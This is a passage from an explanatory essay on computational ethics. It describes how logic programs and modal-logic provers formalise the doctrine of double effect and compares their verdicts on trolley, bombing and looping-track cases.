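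Pereira and Saptawijaya also put a heavy rock on the bridge next to the man. Shoving the rock kills nobody, so it satisfies the constraint and is preferred to watching. In another variant, either the man or the rock is on the bridge, but not both, and the program has solutions for each situation. With the ordinary preference, the program would have discarded watching when only the man was there, in favour of shoving the absent rock. They replaced it with a preference that discards watching only when the rock is on the bridge.

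In ordinary language, the runs for Hank and Ian support these justifications:

```
Hank may throw the switch, because
    throwing it saves the five,
    it kills one man, but not intentionally, and
    if he watches, five people die.
```

Ian may not shove the man, because
    shoving him saves the five by an intentional killing.
```

The last line of Hank's justification would not appear in a proof tree for either ending, because ACORDA compares deaths in a separate procedure that inspects finished solutions.

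### Who decided that the killing was intentional?

The programs matched the majority's verdicts in all six trolley cases that Pereira and Saptawijaya tried. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) object that the program "directly embeds the moral requirement into the model of the situation", because its author has specified in advance which killing is intentional. They repeat the objection in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), arguing that statements specific to each action supply the moral appraisal, when the program should derive it from the situation and the ethical rules.

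Changing "ni_kill" to "i_kill" in Hank's program makes ACORDA forbid him to throw the switch, with a derivation as rigorous as before. Nothing else in the program conflicts with the new label. The match with the experiments is therefore weak evidence that the program captures what people object to on the footbridge, because its author knew the experimental verdicts when writing the labels.

In their later survey, Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that they model each case individually, and that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules in that case and on the doctrine to be upheld. For example, to represent Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, a more permissive variant of double effect, the longer 2009 version of *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* keeps the constraint against intentional killing but uses a new, handwritten definition of the term.

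Still, the labels are less arbitrary than the objection implies. In Ian's program, "i_kill" depends on whether a human being stops the train. In the 2009 version, every double-effect program except Hank's uses the same two rules, with small variations. The killing is intentional if a person stops or slows the trolley, and not if an object does. In two other cases, Victor can throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and Walter can throw one that collapses the footbridge with a man on it. The rules forbid Victor's act, because the man stops the trolley, and allow Walter's, because the bridge does. Most people agree with both verdicts.

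This is a rough criterion for using someone as a means, but it fails if Hank's case changes slightly. Suppose the man on his side track is heavy enough to stop the trolley. He then stops the trolley and dies, so Ian's rule would classify the killing as intentional, even though the five would have been just as safe if the side track had been empty. Berreby and colleagues note that the conditions in Ian's rule could describe either case. Applying the doctrine requires knowing whether the five survive because the man stopped the trolley, so a program must represent what causes what. In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya later replaced the labels with a test of what would have happened without the harm.

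### From events to a verdict

Berreby and colleagues begin with a description of the world that contains no moral terms, and apply ethical rules to it afterwards. Their 2017 framework divides the work among four models:

1. An action model simulates an act and produces an event trace, a record of what happens and what is the case at each moment.
2. A causal model takes the event trace and produces a causal trace, a record of what led to what.
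3. A model of the Good classifies events as good or bad.
4. A model of the Right uses the causal trace, and usually the classification of events, to decide which acts are permissible.

The worked example in the 2017 paper is medical. Their 2015 trolley program does not have these four named parts, but its published traces can illustrate the same steps.

The action model uses the event calculus, a method for representing change in logic programs that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Events happen at numbered moments and start or end states such as "the train is on section 2". The programmer lists each event's preconditions and effects. Some events are actions, which need an agent, while others happen automatically once their preconditions hold. For example, the train automatically moves to the next section or crashes into anyone on the section it has reached.

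Both dilemmas take place in one scene. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, and the five are on section 4. One person is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker is on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track. These are the main events in each simulation:

| Moment | If the agent throws the switch | If the agent pushes the onlooker |
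|---|---|---|
| 0 | the switch moves the train to side section 0 | the onlooker lands on main section 2; the train leaves main section 0 |
| 1 | the train leaves side section 0 | the train leaves main section 1 |
| 2 | the train leaves side section 1 | the train hits the onlooker and stops |
| 3 | the train leaves side section 2 | |
| 4 | the train hits the person on side section 3 and stops | |

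The published trace for the switch also contains an error. At moment 0 the train also runs forward along the main track, so at moment 1 it is on both tracks. Only one automatic event can happen at a time, and the run along the side track takes precedence, after which the duplicate train disappears. The five therefore survive in this simulation partly because of a scheduling rule, which is not a moral reason to throw the switch. The error does not affect the verdict, but readers can find it only because the program records its steps.

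The causal model needs three main rules, given here without some of their details. T is a moment, and T+1 is the next one:

```
consequence(Event, State) if occurs(Event, T), effect(Event, State),
                             holds(State, T+1).
consequence(State, Event) if holds(State, T), precondition(State, Event),
                             occurs(Event, T).
consequence(A, C) if consequence(A, B), consequence(B, C).
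```

One effect of the push is that the onlooker is on section 2. His being there is a precondition of the crash, and the crash occurs. By the third rule, the crash is therefore a consequence of the push, so the programmer doesn't have to state separately that pushing someone off a bridge kills him.

Saving the five is harder to represent, because it consists in a crash that never happens. Berreby and colleagues therefore define prevention separately. One event prevents another if it ends a state on which the other depended, directly or through a chain of further events, while everything else the other event needed was in place and the other event did not occur. Throwing the switch ends the train's presence on main section 0, the start of a chain that would have led to section 4. Pushing the onlooker breaks no link in that chain. The crash into him does, because it ends the train's presence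 on section 2. With the names simplified, the program derives:

```
prevents(switch, crash(five)).             (if the agent throws the switch)
prevents(crash(onlooker), crash(five)).    (if the agent pushes)
```

These two lines express the difference between the cases without using moral words. They also cover the heavy man on Hank's side track. In the simulation of the switch, the person on the side track stops the train, but stopping it there prevents nothing.

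Next comes the model of the Good. In the 2017 version, an event that involves N people is bad with respect to a right R if it violates R:

```
bad(Event, N, R) if effect(Event, involves(N)), effect(Event, neg(R)), right(R).
```

The trolley program uses a simpler rule of the same type, which makes an event undesirable if it violates a right. A crash ends the life of whoever is hit, and the programmer treats life as a right, so each crash is undesirable.

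The doctrine of double effect belongs to the model of the Right. Four rules in the trolley program deal with harm used as a means, and the one that matters here is:

```
impermissible(Act) if consequence(Act, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
                      undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
```

Let E1 be the crash into the onlooker and E2 the crash into the five. All four conditions hold for the push, and the justification would read:

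```
The push is impermissible, because
    it leads to the train's hitting the onlooker,
    that crash prevents the train from hitting the five, and
    each crash violates, or would violate, a right to life.
```

Throwing the switch also leads to a fatal crash, but that crash prevents nothing, so the rule does not apply. Another check compares the harm an act causes with the harm it prevents. Here one person dies and five are saved. If the programmer reverses the numbers, throwing the switch becomes impermissible.

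Most of the trace consists of steps that the derivation needs but that count neither for nor against the act. The published trace for the push has twelve lines, and only two of them contain anything a person could cite as a normative reason. In the following table the first row comes from one of these lines, and the next two come from the other:

| Part of the trace | Role in a moral justification |
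|---|---|
| The crash ends the onlooker's life | counts against pushing him |
| The train does not hit the five | counts in favour of pushing him |
| The first crash prevents the second | shows that the harm is the means, which the doctrine treats as decisive |
| The train runs from section to section; a crash takes priority over a run | explains how the harm comes about, but is not a reason |

The numbers are in the facts about the groups, not in the trace, so a justification that mentions five lives has to draw on those facts.

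Throwing the switch is permissible only because the program finds no rule that forbids it. A full justification would have to list the prohibitions and explain why each one does not apply, but it would not show that Hank ought to throw the switch. The trolley program requires the agent to choose exactly one act, either throwing the switch or pushing, so it never compares either with doing nothing. ACORDA includes watching among Hank's options and can therefore recommend throwing the switch over doing nothing.

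### What the programmer still decides

The programmer no longer writes that a killing is intentional, but does write that a crash ends lives, how many people are in each group, and that life is a right. In the 2017 framework the programmer also chooses weights, which can make one right more important than another or a child's life count for more than an adult's. The rights and weights are moral assumptions, but the effects of a crash are facts that people can agree on even if they disagree about double effect. The program infers the role of the death from these facts, which partly answers the objection to ACORDA.

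However, the way a programmer describes the facts can affect the verdict even when the story stays the same. In the trolley program a single event, the crash, both kills the onlooker and stops the train. But the impact would stop the train even if he survived, so his death itself saves nobody. If a programmer replaces the crash with two events, a collision that stops the train and a death that results from it, the collision saves the five without itself ending a life, and the death saves nobody. No event then meets all the conditions of the rule about means, so the program permits the push, unless the programmer has also listed a right not to be struck by trains.

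Ian could offer the same excuse in words: he intended the man to block the trolley, not to die. This would not excuse him under Warren Quinn's version of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes. Quinn's test is whether harm comes to people because the agent deliberately involved them in something to further his purpose by way of their involvement. The harm itself need not be useful. A rule based on Quinn's account would check whether the event that saves the five involves the man and leads to his being harmed, and it would forbid the push whether the programmer represented the crash as one event or two. The original rule gives the expected verdict partly because the program happens to represent the crash as one event.

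The program does not represent intentions either. Berreby and colleagues treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it, which merges the doctrine's separate conditions on means and intention. Suppose Hank has long wanted the man on the side track dead and throws the switch for that reason. The program gives the same verdict as before because the tracks, the train and the crash are unchanged, but the doctrine permits the death only as an unintended side effect. In 2017 Berreby and colleagues acknowledged that their framework handled intention only implicitly. One of its rules, based on Kant's principle that nobody may treat people merely as means, refers explicitly to an agent's aims. The programmer has to enter those aims by hand, as with "ni_kill" in Hank's program.

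### Replacing one module at a time

The 2017 framework can apply eight ethical principles to the same facts. Its test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments. If 100 patients take Alpha, 15 recover, 20 die and 65 remain ill. With Beta, 30 recover, 25 die and 45 remain ill. With Gamma, 50 recover, 30 die and 20 remain ill, but 30 of the 50 recover fully only because they receive organs from the 30 who died.

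Berreby and colleagues ran the example with two models of the Good. In the first, the good is helpfulness, which a cure displays and a death negates. In the second, it is respect for the right to life. They changed nothing else, and got these verdicts from three of the principles:

| Principle | Permissible if the good is helpfulness | Permissible if the good is respect for the right to life |
|---|---|---|
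| Benefits must not be smaller than costs | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Act utilitarianism (choose the best total outcome) | Gamma | Alpha |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Double effect excludes Gamma under both models of the Good, because the deaths supply the organs for the cures. As in the footbridge case, the killing is a means to the good, and the program derives this from the causal trace. Whether double effect permits Alpha depends on the model. If the good is helpfulness, Alpha fails because it kills more patients than it cures.

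The second model's rule for good events explains the reversal under act utilitarianism. An event that involves people and does not violate the right counts as good, so the program counts each patient who remains ill as a benefit. Alpha therefore scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, against 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, and ranks first although it cures the fewest people. A doctor who finds this absurd can rewrite that rule without changing the medical facts or the definition of utilitarianism. ACORDA's label "i_kill" does not let a critic change the moral judgment separately, because it combines a claim about what caused what with a moral classification of the result.

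Separate modules must still be compatible. The 2017 double-effect rule checks whether a bad event causes a good one but, unlike the 2015 rules, does not mention prevention. This is enough for Gamma, where the deaths lead to cures. On the footbridge, the man's death causes no good event and only prevents a second crash. If a programmer moved the trolley scene into the 2017 framework, with a weight of one for each life, the rule about means would therefore not forbid the push. The rule about costs and benefits counts only the events that an act causes, so it would forbid both the push and the switch because of the one death, without counting the five lives saved. To restore the usual verdicts, the programmer would have to put prevention back into the causal model and the model of the Right, but could leave the description of the tracks, the train and the people unchanged.

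## Terror bombing and tactical bombing: testing whether a harm is a means or a side effect

In terror bombing, an air force bombs a residential district so that the deaths will terrify the enemy into ending a war. In tactical bombing, it bombs a military target whose loss will itself end the war, and foresees that the explosion will also kill civilians nearby. The doctrine of double effect forbids terror bombing and accepts tactical bombing, even when both end the war and kill the same number of civilians.

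The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether someone may kill in self-defence. He answered that one act can have two effects, here the defender's survival and the attacker's death, and that the defender need intend only the first. Modern versions have more conditions. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) states that an act fails the doctrine if it is bad in itself, if one of its bad consequences is a means to a good one, if the agent intended a bad consequence, or if the bad consequences outweigh the good ones.

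The two raids have equal costs and benefits but differ in the role of the civilian deaths, which terrify the enemy in terror bombing and achieve nothing in tactical bombing. Pereira and Saptawijaya built a test for this role. They took the cases from Scanlon's book *Moral Dimensions*, though Scanlon denies that an agent's intention determines whether an act is permissible. The test replaces the handwritten label "i_kill" in their ACORDA programs with a question about what would have happened if the civilians had survived.

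### Adapting Pearl's three steps

Suppose that an agent performs an act to achieve some goal, and that the act also has a morally wrong effect. The test is whether this statement is true:

> If the wrong effect had not happened, the agent would not have achieved the goal.

The test uses the counterfactual statement "if the harm had not occurred, the goal would not have been achieved". If the statement is true, the harm was a means to the goal and the act is impermissible. Otherwise the harm was a side effect, and the act passes the test. For both terror bombing and tactical bombing, the statement becomes "if the civilians had survived, the war would not have ended".

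The "if" of ordinary logic cannot express a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if the facts had been different. In ordinary logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The civilians did die, so "if they survived, the war went on" and "if they survived, the war ended" are both true, and neither is informative. Evaluating a counterfactual requires a changed version of the situation and a rule about what may change.

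The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied such a rule. In his theory, a causal model has background variables, which the model doesn't explain, and other variables, each with a function that computes its value. His procedure first uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables. It then fixes the value of the variable in the "if" part, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, and computes the probability of the "then" part in the modified model.

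Pereira and Saptawijaya carry these steps over to logic programs and leave out the probabilities. Rules take the place of Pearl's functions, because a rule has a direction, as a cause does. Abducibles take the place of his background variables, because no rule has them as its head. Their procedure for "if P had been true, Q would have been true" is:

1. **Abduction.** Treat the opposites of P and Q as observations, along with anything else known about the case. Find abducibles that explain the observations without violating an integrity constraint, and add them to the program.
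2. **Intervention.** For each atom B in P, add the rule "B if make(B)", and add the condition "not make_not(B)" to every existing rule with B as its head. (If there is no such rule, add "B if not make_not(B)".) Then add the fact "make(B)" to switch B on, or "make_not(B)" to switch it off.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the well-founded model of the changed program. The counterfactual is valid if Q is true in it and no constraint is violated.

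The extra condition works like "not absent" in the library program: adding "make_not(B)" blocks the old rule without deleting it.

### Running the test on both raids

With the abbreviations spelled out, the program for terror bombing is:

```
war_ends if terror.
terror if civilians_killed.
civilians_killed if civilian_target_hit.
civilian_target_hit if terror_bombing.
```

The only possible assumption is that "terror_bombing" is true. The observations are "civilians_killed" and "war_ends". The computer works backwards from either observation to "terror_bombing". Since this is the only explanation, the computer adds it as a fact.

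The "if" part of the counterfactual is "not civilians_killed". One rule has "civilians_killed" as its head, and the intervention changes that rule and adds two lines:

```
civilians_killed if civilian_target_hit, not make_not(civilians_killed).
civilians_killed if make(civilians_killed).
make_not(civilians_killed).
```

The first of these rules now fails because of the new fact, and the second fails because nothing yields "make(civilians_killed)". Without deaths there is no terror, so the war does not end. The counterfactual is valid, so the killing was a means and terror bombing is impermissible.

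The program for tactical bombing has three rules:

```
war_ends if military_target_hit.
military_target_hit if tactical_bombing.
civilians_killed if tactical_bombing.
```

The observations are the same, and "tactical_bombing" explains them. The intervention changes the last rule to:

```
civilians_killed if tactical_bombing, not make_not(civilians_killed).
```

Once again the civilians survive. But the bombs still hit the military target, and the war still ends. The counterfactual is not valid, so the killing was a side effect and the raid passes. These are the resulting models:

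| Program | True before the intervention | True after it | False after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bombing | terror_bombing, civilian_target_hit, civilians_killed, terror, war_ends | terror_bombing, civilian_target_hit, make_not(civilians_killed) | civilians_killed, terror, war_ends, make(civilians_killed) |
| Tactical bombing | tactical_bombing, military_target_hit, civilians_killed, war_ends | tactical_bombing, military_target_hit, war_ends, make_not(civilians_killed) | civilians_killed, make(civilians_killed) |

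The intervention has to remove the harm but keep the act that caused it. In the changed terror bombing program, therefore, bombs fall on the district and everybody in it survives. This is physically absurd, but if the intervention cancelled the raid instead of the deaths, neither war would end, and the test could not distinguish terror bombing from tactical bombing.

Pereira and Saptawijaya implemented the procedure in a prototype called QUALM. It time-stamps every fact, so it can treat a counterfactual as a temporary change to the past. If the facts of the case belong to moment 1 and the present is moment 2, QUALM inserts the intervention at 1.01 and answers the query at moment 2. It can then cancel the intervention at 1.02, so that the record of what actually happened stays intact for later queries.

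In ordinary language, the two runs support these justifications:

```
Terror bombing is impermissible, because
    it kills civilians, and
    if they had survived, the war would not have ended.

Tactical bombing passes the test, because
    even if the civilians had survived, the war would still have ended.
```

The second justification uses an "even if" statement, which Pereira and Saptawijaya call a semifactual. They mention it as an alternative, and it is the better reply to a critic. A counterfactual can fail merely because the program leaves the outcome open, whereas the semifactual is valid only if the program derives that the war would have ended.

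The programmer has less opportunity to write the verdict into the facts than in ACORDA. The same question applies to both raids, and the answer depends on which rules lead to "war_ends". Pereira and Saptawijaya also point out that an integrity constraint against intentional killing works only if someone has described the case in enough detail. The programmer still decides which effect is morally wrong and which is the goal.

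In their shorter paper on the method, Pereira and Saptawijaya also suggest running the procedure in reverse, so that the user gives only the outcome and the computer searches for interventions that would have changed it. With either program, a user who asked what could have prevented the deaths would learn that cancelling the raid would have done so. They present this as a possible extension, not an existing feature of QUALM.

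### When the war would have ended anyway

The next two programs are the writer's own variants on Pereira and Saptawijaya's and are not published examples. In the first, an earthquake strikes the enemy's capital on the night of the terror raid, and would by itself cause enough terror to end the war. This takes two more lines:

```
terror if earthquake.
earthquake.
```

The same intervention makes "civilians_killed" false, but "terror" is still true because of the earthquake, so the war still ends. The counterfactual is therefore no longer valid, and the program classifies the killing as a side effect. It now permits the raid, even though the crew drop the same bombs on the same houses for the same purpose.

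Pereira and Saptawijaya evaluate their counterfactuals from the perspective of the agent who acts. A crew who have not heard about the earthquake would therefore use the original program, which forbids the raid. When they learn about it, the raid becomes permissible because they now know that the killing is unnecessary.

Another condition of the doctrine of double effect might still rule out the raid. If the war is about to end anyway, the raid kills people and gains nothing, so it would fail a comparison with staying at home. But the justification would then be that the raid is wasteful. It would omit the objection that distinguishes terror bombing, which is that the crew are using people's deaths to frighten others.

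The raid also passes the test if the earthquake is merely possible, with the programmer listing "earthquake" among the abducibles instead of entering it as a fact. The raid alone explains the observations, and on Pereira and Saptawijaya's definitions an abducible that the explanation leaves out is undefined. After the intervention, "terror" and "war_ends" are undefined too. The program cannot derive that the war would have continued, so the counterfactual fails and the raid passes. The corresponding semifactual also fails, because the program cannot derive that the war would have ended. A cautious programmer could require the semifactual to hold before calling any harm a side effect, but this would not help when the earthquake is certain.

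Pereira and Saptawijaya describe the same pattern in an example without moral content. Lightning strikes during a storm, and a dry forest burns. The counterfactual "if there had been no lightning, the forest would not have burned" is valid if the storm is the whole background, but not if the background also includes a barbecue that would have set fire to the forest. They suggest that a sceptical evaluation could check the counterfactual against each possible background. Their result is correct for the forest example, and a difficulty arises only when the counterfactual also has to identify what someone used as a means.

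Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid the difficulty in one of their military examples. Two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and the deaths caused by either would be enough to terrify the enemy. If the computer removed only one country's killings, the other's would still end the war, so each country could call its own killings a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya instead treat the raid as the joint action of a single agent and remove both sets of deaths at once. The war then continues, so the raid is impermissible.

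This reasoning does not justify removing an earthquake, because an earthquake is not an ally. The programmer also can't switch off every other cause along with the deaths. In the tactical program, switching off both "civilians_killed" and "military_target_hit" prevents the war from ending, even though the deaths contributed nothing. That counterfactual is valid, so tactical bombing would also be impermissible under this test.

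### When the enemy need only believe it

In the second variant there is no earthquake. The enemy's leaders see a ruined district and assume that everyone in it is dead, and this belief terrifies them:

```
war_ends if terror.
terror if believed_killed.
believed_killed if civilian_target_hit.
civilians_killed if civilian_target_hit.
civilian_target_hit if terror_bombing.
```

The intervention again makes "civilians_killed" false. The bombs still hit the district, the leaders still believe its inhabitants are dead, and the war still ends, so the killing counts as a side effect and the raid passes the test.

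The program now has the same shape as the one for tactical bombing, with one branch leading from the raid to peace and another to the deaths. The test depends only on this shape, so it gives the same result for both cases.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised this difficulty for the doctrine itself. He argued that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. His plan would work just as well if they then came back to life, so perhaps he does not intend their deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The deaths are so close to what the bomber does intend that calling them a side effect looks like an evasion, but it is hard to specify how close an effect must be to count as intended. Ian's excuse on the footbridge, that he intended the man to block the trolley and not to die, is the same kind of evasion.

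A programmer could restore the usual verdict by having the belief depend on the deaths:

```
believed_killed if civilians_killed.
```

This rule would be right if the leaders had counted the bodies, but wrong if they had only seen photographs of the ruins. It is hard to believe that the raid is impermissible in the first case and permissible in the second. The alternative is to test a different effect, the bombs hitting the district. "If no bombs had hit the district, the war would not have ended" is valid in this variant. This test is close to Quinn's version of the doctrine, on which the wrong lies in harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plan. But the programmer has to choose hitting the district as the morally wrong effect before the test begins, and the resulting justification leaves out the deaths.

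### Asking what the deaths actually did

The counterfactual test shows whether the deaths were needed to end the war. In the earthquake variant, the deaths were not needed but may still have helped to end the war. Two accounts in answer set programming trace what events actually caused.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) extend their framework for the trolley cases in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*. As before, causal links run from events to their effects, and from those effects to the automatic events they trigger. If the programmer represents the killing and the surrender as automatic events, the killing causes terror and terror causes the surrender, so the killing causes the surrender. An earthquake does not break any of these links, so a rule against harmful means that relied on them would still forbid the raid.

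Causal links of this type say nothing about alternatives, so Berreby and colleagues add four tests that do. The program generates a tree of simulations in which the agents make different choices, and compares the outcomes. Suppose that the raid is the only choice anyone has to make. The tests then give these answers about the raid and the end of the war:

| Test | Question | Without the earthquake | With it |
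|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual validity | Without the raid, and with all other choices unchanged, would the war have continued? | yes | no |
| Cruciality | Was the raid the only way to end the war? | yes | no |
| Extrinsic necessity | Without the raid, would the war have ended whatever anyone did? | no | yes |
| Elicited necessity | Once the raid had happened, was the end of the war unavoidable? | yes | yes |

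These tests are meant to adjust an agent's responsibility, which extrinsic necessity tends to reduce. Berreby and colleagues give the example of a person who walks across a motorway and is hit by a car, when another car would otherwise have hit them. People would not usually hold the first driver fully liable. A gang member who commits a murder can also say that another member would have done it otherwise, but condemning him still seems right. A terror bomber who appeals to the earthquake is more like the gang member.

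However, the tests cannot replace Pereira and Saptawijaya's question about the civilians. Berreby and colleagues apply them only to actions and omissions, because responsibility concerns choices. The killing is an automatic result of the bombs, so the tests don't apply to it. They can be applied to the raid, but a tactical raid would get the same four answers as a terror raid, since only the causal links distinguish the two.

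The causal links also need refinement. The 2018 paper leaves for future work cases with more causes than necessary and cases where one cause forestalls another. Its rule for "causes" does not check whether a state already held before the event, so if the earthquake had terrified the enemy a day before the raid, the program would still record the killing as a cause of terror.

Sarmiento and colleagues handle cases with several sufficient causes by formalising a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act, but this question fails in such cases. In one of Sarmiento and colleagues' examples, two factories discharge waste water into a lake at the same time, and either discharge is enough to leave a village without drinking water. The village would still have lost its water if only one factory had discharged waste,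 so by the lawyers' test neither caused the loss.

On Wright's test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. Each factory's discharge belongs to its own such set, so both are causes. If one discharge had ruined the water before the other took effect, only the earlier one would be a cause.

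For a single statement, such as "the enemy is terrified", their definition comes down to three conditions. An event is a direct cause of the statement's being true at some later time if

- the event makes the statement true;
- the statement was not true just before;
- it has remained true ever since.

The program finds more distant causes by looking for whatever triggered the direct ones. Sarmiento and colleagues translate the definition into ASP and prove the translation sound and complete, so the solver finds all the causes that fit the definition and no others.

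The definition distinguishes three cases in the earthquake variant. If the deaths and the earthquake cause terror at the same moment, both are causes, and the killing is a means to peace. If the raid comes first, only the killing is a cause. If the earthquake comes first and the enemy is already terrified, the killing is not a cause of terror. That last result is correct about what caused the terror, but it favors the crew. They killed people to spread terror, and their killings fall outside the rule about means only because the raid came too late.

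Joseph Halpern and Pearl's rival definition keeps the counterfactual test but lets the analyst fix other events by hand before applying it. For example, one could suppose that the earthquake had not happened and then ask whether the deaths made a difference. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this can involve situations that violate the way the world works, and that the conditions on what one may fix are partly a matter of policy. They want to establish causes purely from facts and judge responsibility afterwards.

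Neither ASP account solves the problem of closeness. In the belief variant, the deaths did not contribute to the leaders' belief, so they were not a cause of peace on any of these definitions.

### Representing the intention itself

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, do not use a logic program. They work in a modal logic, which has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires or intends at a given time, and a theorem prover checks whether an act meets the doctrine's conditions. In their version, an act complies if

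1. it is not forbidden;
2. its net benefit exceeds some positive threshold;
3. the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act.

Their 2017 system implements the first four and tests the fourth with a counterfactual of their own. A bad effect is a mere side effect if the good effect can still be achieved after removing the things involved in the bad one. If a stone breaks a window, for example, removing the stone leaves the window whole, so throwing the stone was a means. The prover runs this test by deleting every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect and checking whether the good effect still follows.

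In the belief variant, the result depends on removing the civilians themselves rather than only their deaths. Without the civilians, the program has no statement that hitting the district leads the enemy to believe them dead. The war then continues, so the harm counts as a means and the raid is impermissible. In the earthquake variant, the fourth condition does not rule out the raid, because the earthquake does not depend on the civilians. The third condition does rule it out, provided that someone has recorded the crew's intention to kill.

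The table below shows how the accounts distinguish the two variants. For the ASP accounts, it assumes a rule that forbids an act if a harm it causes is also a cause of the good end.

| Account | War would have ended anyway | Belief in the deaths is enough |
|---|---|---|
| QUALM | permits the raid | permits the raid |
| Berreby and colleagues, causal links | forbids it | permits it |
| Sarmiento and colleagues | forbids it, unless the enemy was already terrified | permits it |
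| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, condition on means | permits it | forbids it |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, condition on intention | forbids it if the intention to kill is on record | permits it if the crew intend only the belief |

Testing for a means by removing objects can remove too much. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes less intuitive when two events involve the same object, as when someone hits a window with a bat. Removing everything involved in the blow also removes the window, so it does not break. The test could misclassify tactical bombing for a similar reason. If a programmer describes the victims as "residents(town)" and the target as "factory(town)", deleting every statement that mentions the town also deletes the factory. The war then no longer ends, so the deaths appear to have been a means.

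Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their system on two trolley cases, with two people on the main track instead of five. The system allowed the agent to throw the switch and forbade it to push someone in front of the trolley. Each simulation took about a second. The two cases differed only on the fourth condition, so representing intention explicitly did not help to separate them. In both cases, the programmers had entered an obligation to save the two people, from which the prover derived an intention to save them but no intention to kill. Similarly, if a bomber had a duty to end the war, the system would derive that he intends peace, and someone would have to add by hand that he also intends the deaths.

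They nevertheless have a good argument for representing intentions separately. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars have the same options, the same measure of good and bad outcomes, and perform the same act, but only the one without this intention complies with the doctrine. Checking whether a system complies therefore requires access to its intentions. If the system is a black box, one could ask it what it intends, but would have to rely on its honesty.

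They also criticise logic-programming versions of the doctrine, including Pereira and Saptawijaya's, for being unable to express mental states. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of a knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, one could substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and derive that the detective does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. Intentions raise the same problem. A pilot may intend to hit the building with the radio mast without intending to hit the hospital, even if they are the same building. QUALM's bombing programs avoid the contradiction only because they contain no statements about what anyone knows or intends.

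Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018) later formalized the fifth condition in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*. They split it into a desire that the situation were different and a belief that in a different situation one would not perform the act. To prove a counterfactual, the system looks for statements in its description of the world that are consistent with the "if" part and, together with it, prove the "then" part. The condition does not distinguish terror bombing from tactical bombing, since a terror bomber may sincerely wish that the war had never started. It does rule out a raid that QUALM would permit, in which a pilot bombs a military target but would gladly have bombed the town on any other day.

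## The looping track: exceptions, and acts done without knowing all the facts

In 1985 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main line. A bystander can again turn the trolley away from five people and towards one man on the side track. If the side track were empty, the trolley would come round and kill the five from the other direction. They survive only because the man is heavy enough to stop it.

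Pruss (2022) explains that in this Loop case the bystander seems to intend the trolley to hit the man, since the impact saves the five. The doctrine of double effect therefore forbids turning the trolley. Thomson thought the bystander may turn it, asked what difference an extra bit of track could make, and concluded that philosophers should give up the doctrine.

Public opinion on the looping track is divided. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a survey by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which 56% of respondents judged the diversion permissible. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, describes the answers to Hauser's online test as roughly evenly split, although most moral philosophers whose views he knew would allow the diversion. About 90% of Hauser's respondents allowed it when the side track does not loop, and about 90% condemned shoving someone off a bridge.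 A program can match a clear majority in those two cases, but about half of the respondents will disagree with whichever verdict it gives on Loop. According to Metapsychology's review of Kamm's lectures, *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, Thomson later changed her mind about the simpler case and came to hold that a bystander may not turn the trolley even onto an ordinary side track.

### Acting because a harm will occur

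Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect keeps the ban on intended harm but allows the diversion in Loop. It distinguishes acting in order to bring about an effect from acting because the effect will occur. Liao (2008) sets out and criticises Kamm's argument in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*.

Kamm gives the example of a host who wants to have fun, but would not give a party if she had to clean up alone afterwards. She expects her guests to feel indebted to her and help. She therefore gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Her goal is fun, and their help only removes an obstacle to it.

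Kamm sees the same structure in Loop. The trolley first threatens the five from the front, and the bystander turns it to remove that threat. Turning it creates a second threat, from behind, which the man's body will block. Turning the trolley would be pointless if it were not going to hit the man, so the bystander turns it because it will hit him, but not in order to hit him.

This means rejecting a common test for intention, on which people intend an effect if they would refuse to act without it. The host would cancel the party if her guests were not going to help, so by that test she would count as intending their indebtedness. Kamm prefers tests from the philosopher Michael Bratman, on which someone who intends an effect looks for ways to produce it, tries another way if the first fails, and avoids plans that conflict with it. The bystander in Loop need not do any of these things. If the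 trolley were about to jump over the man, the bystander could refuse to give it the extra push that would make it hit him. The bystander could even turn the trolley and then try to pull the man off the track. If the rescue succeeded, the five would be no worse off than if nobody had done anything.

Kamm has reservations about the doctrine and, as Otsuka notes, raises several problems for it herself. Still, it offers a definite prediction for a program to reproduce: the bystander may turn the trolley towards a man already on the loop, but may not do something extra to make it hit him.

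### Two programs for the loop

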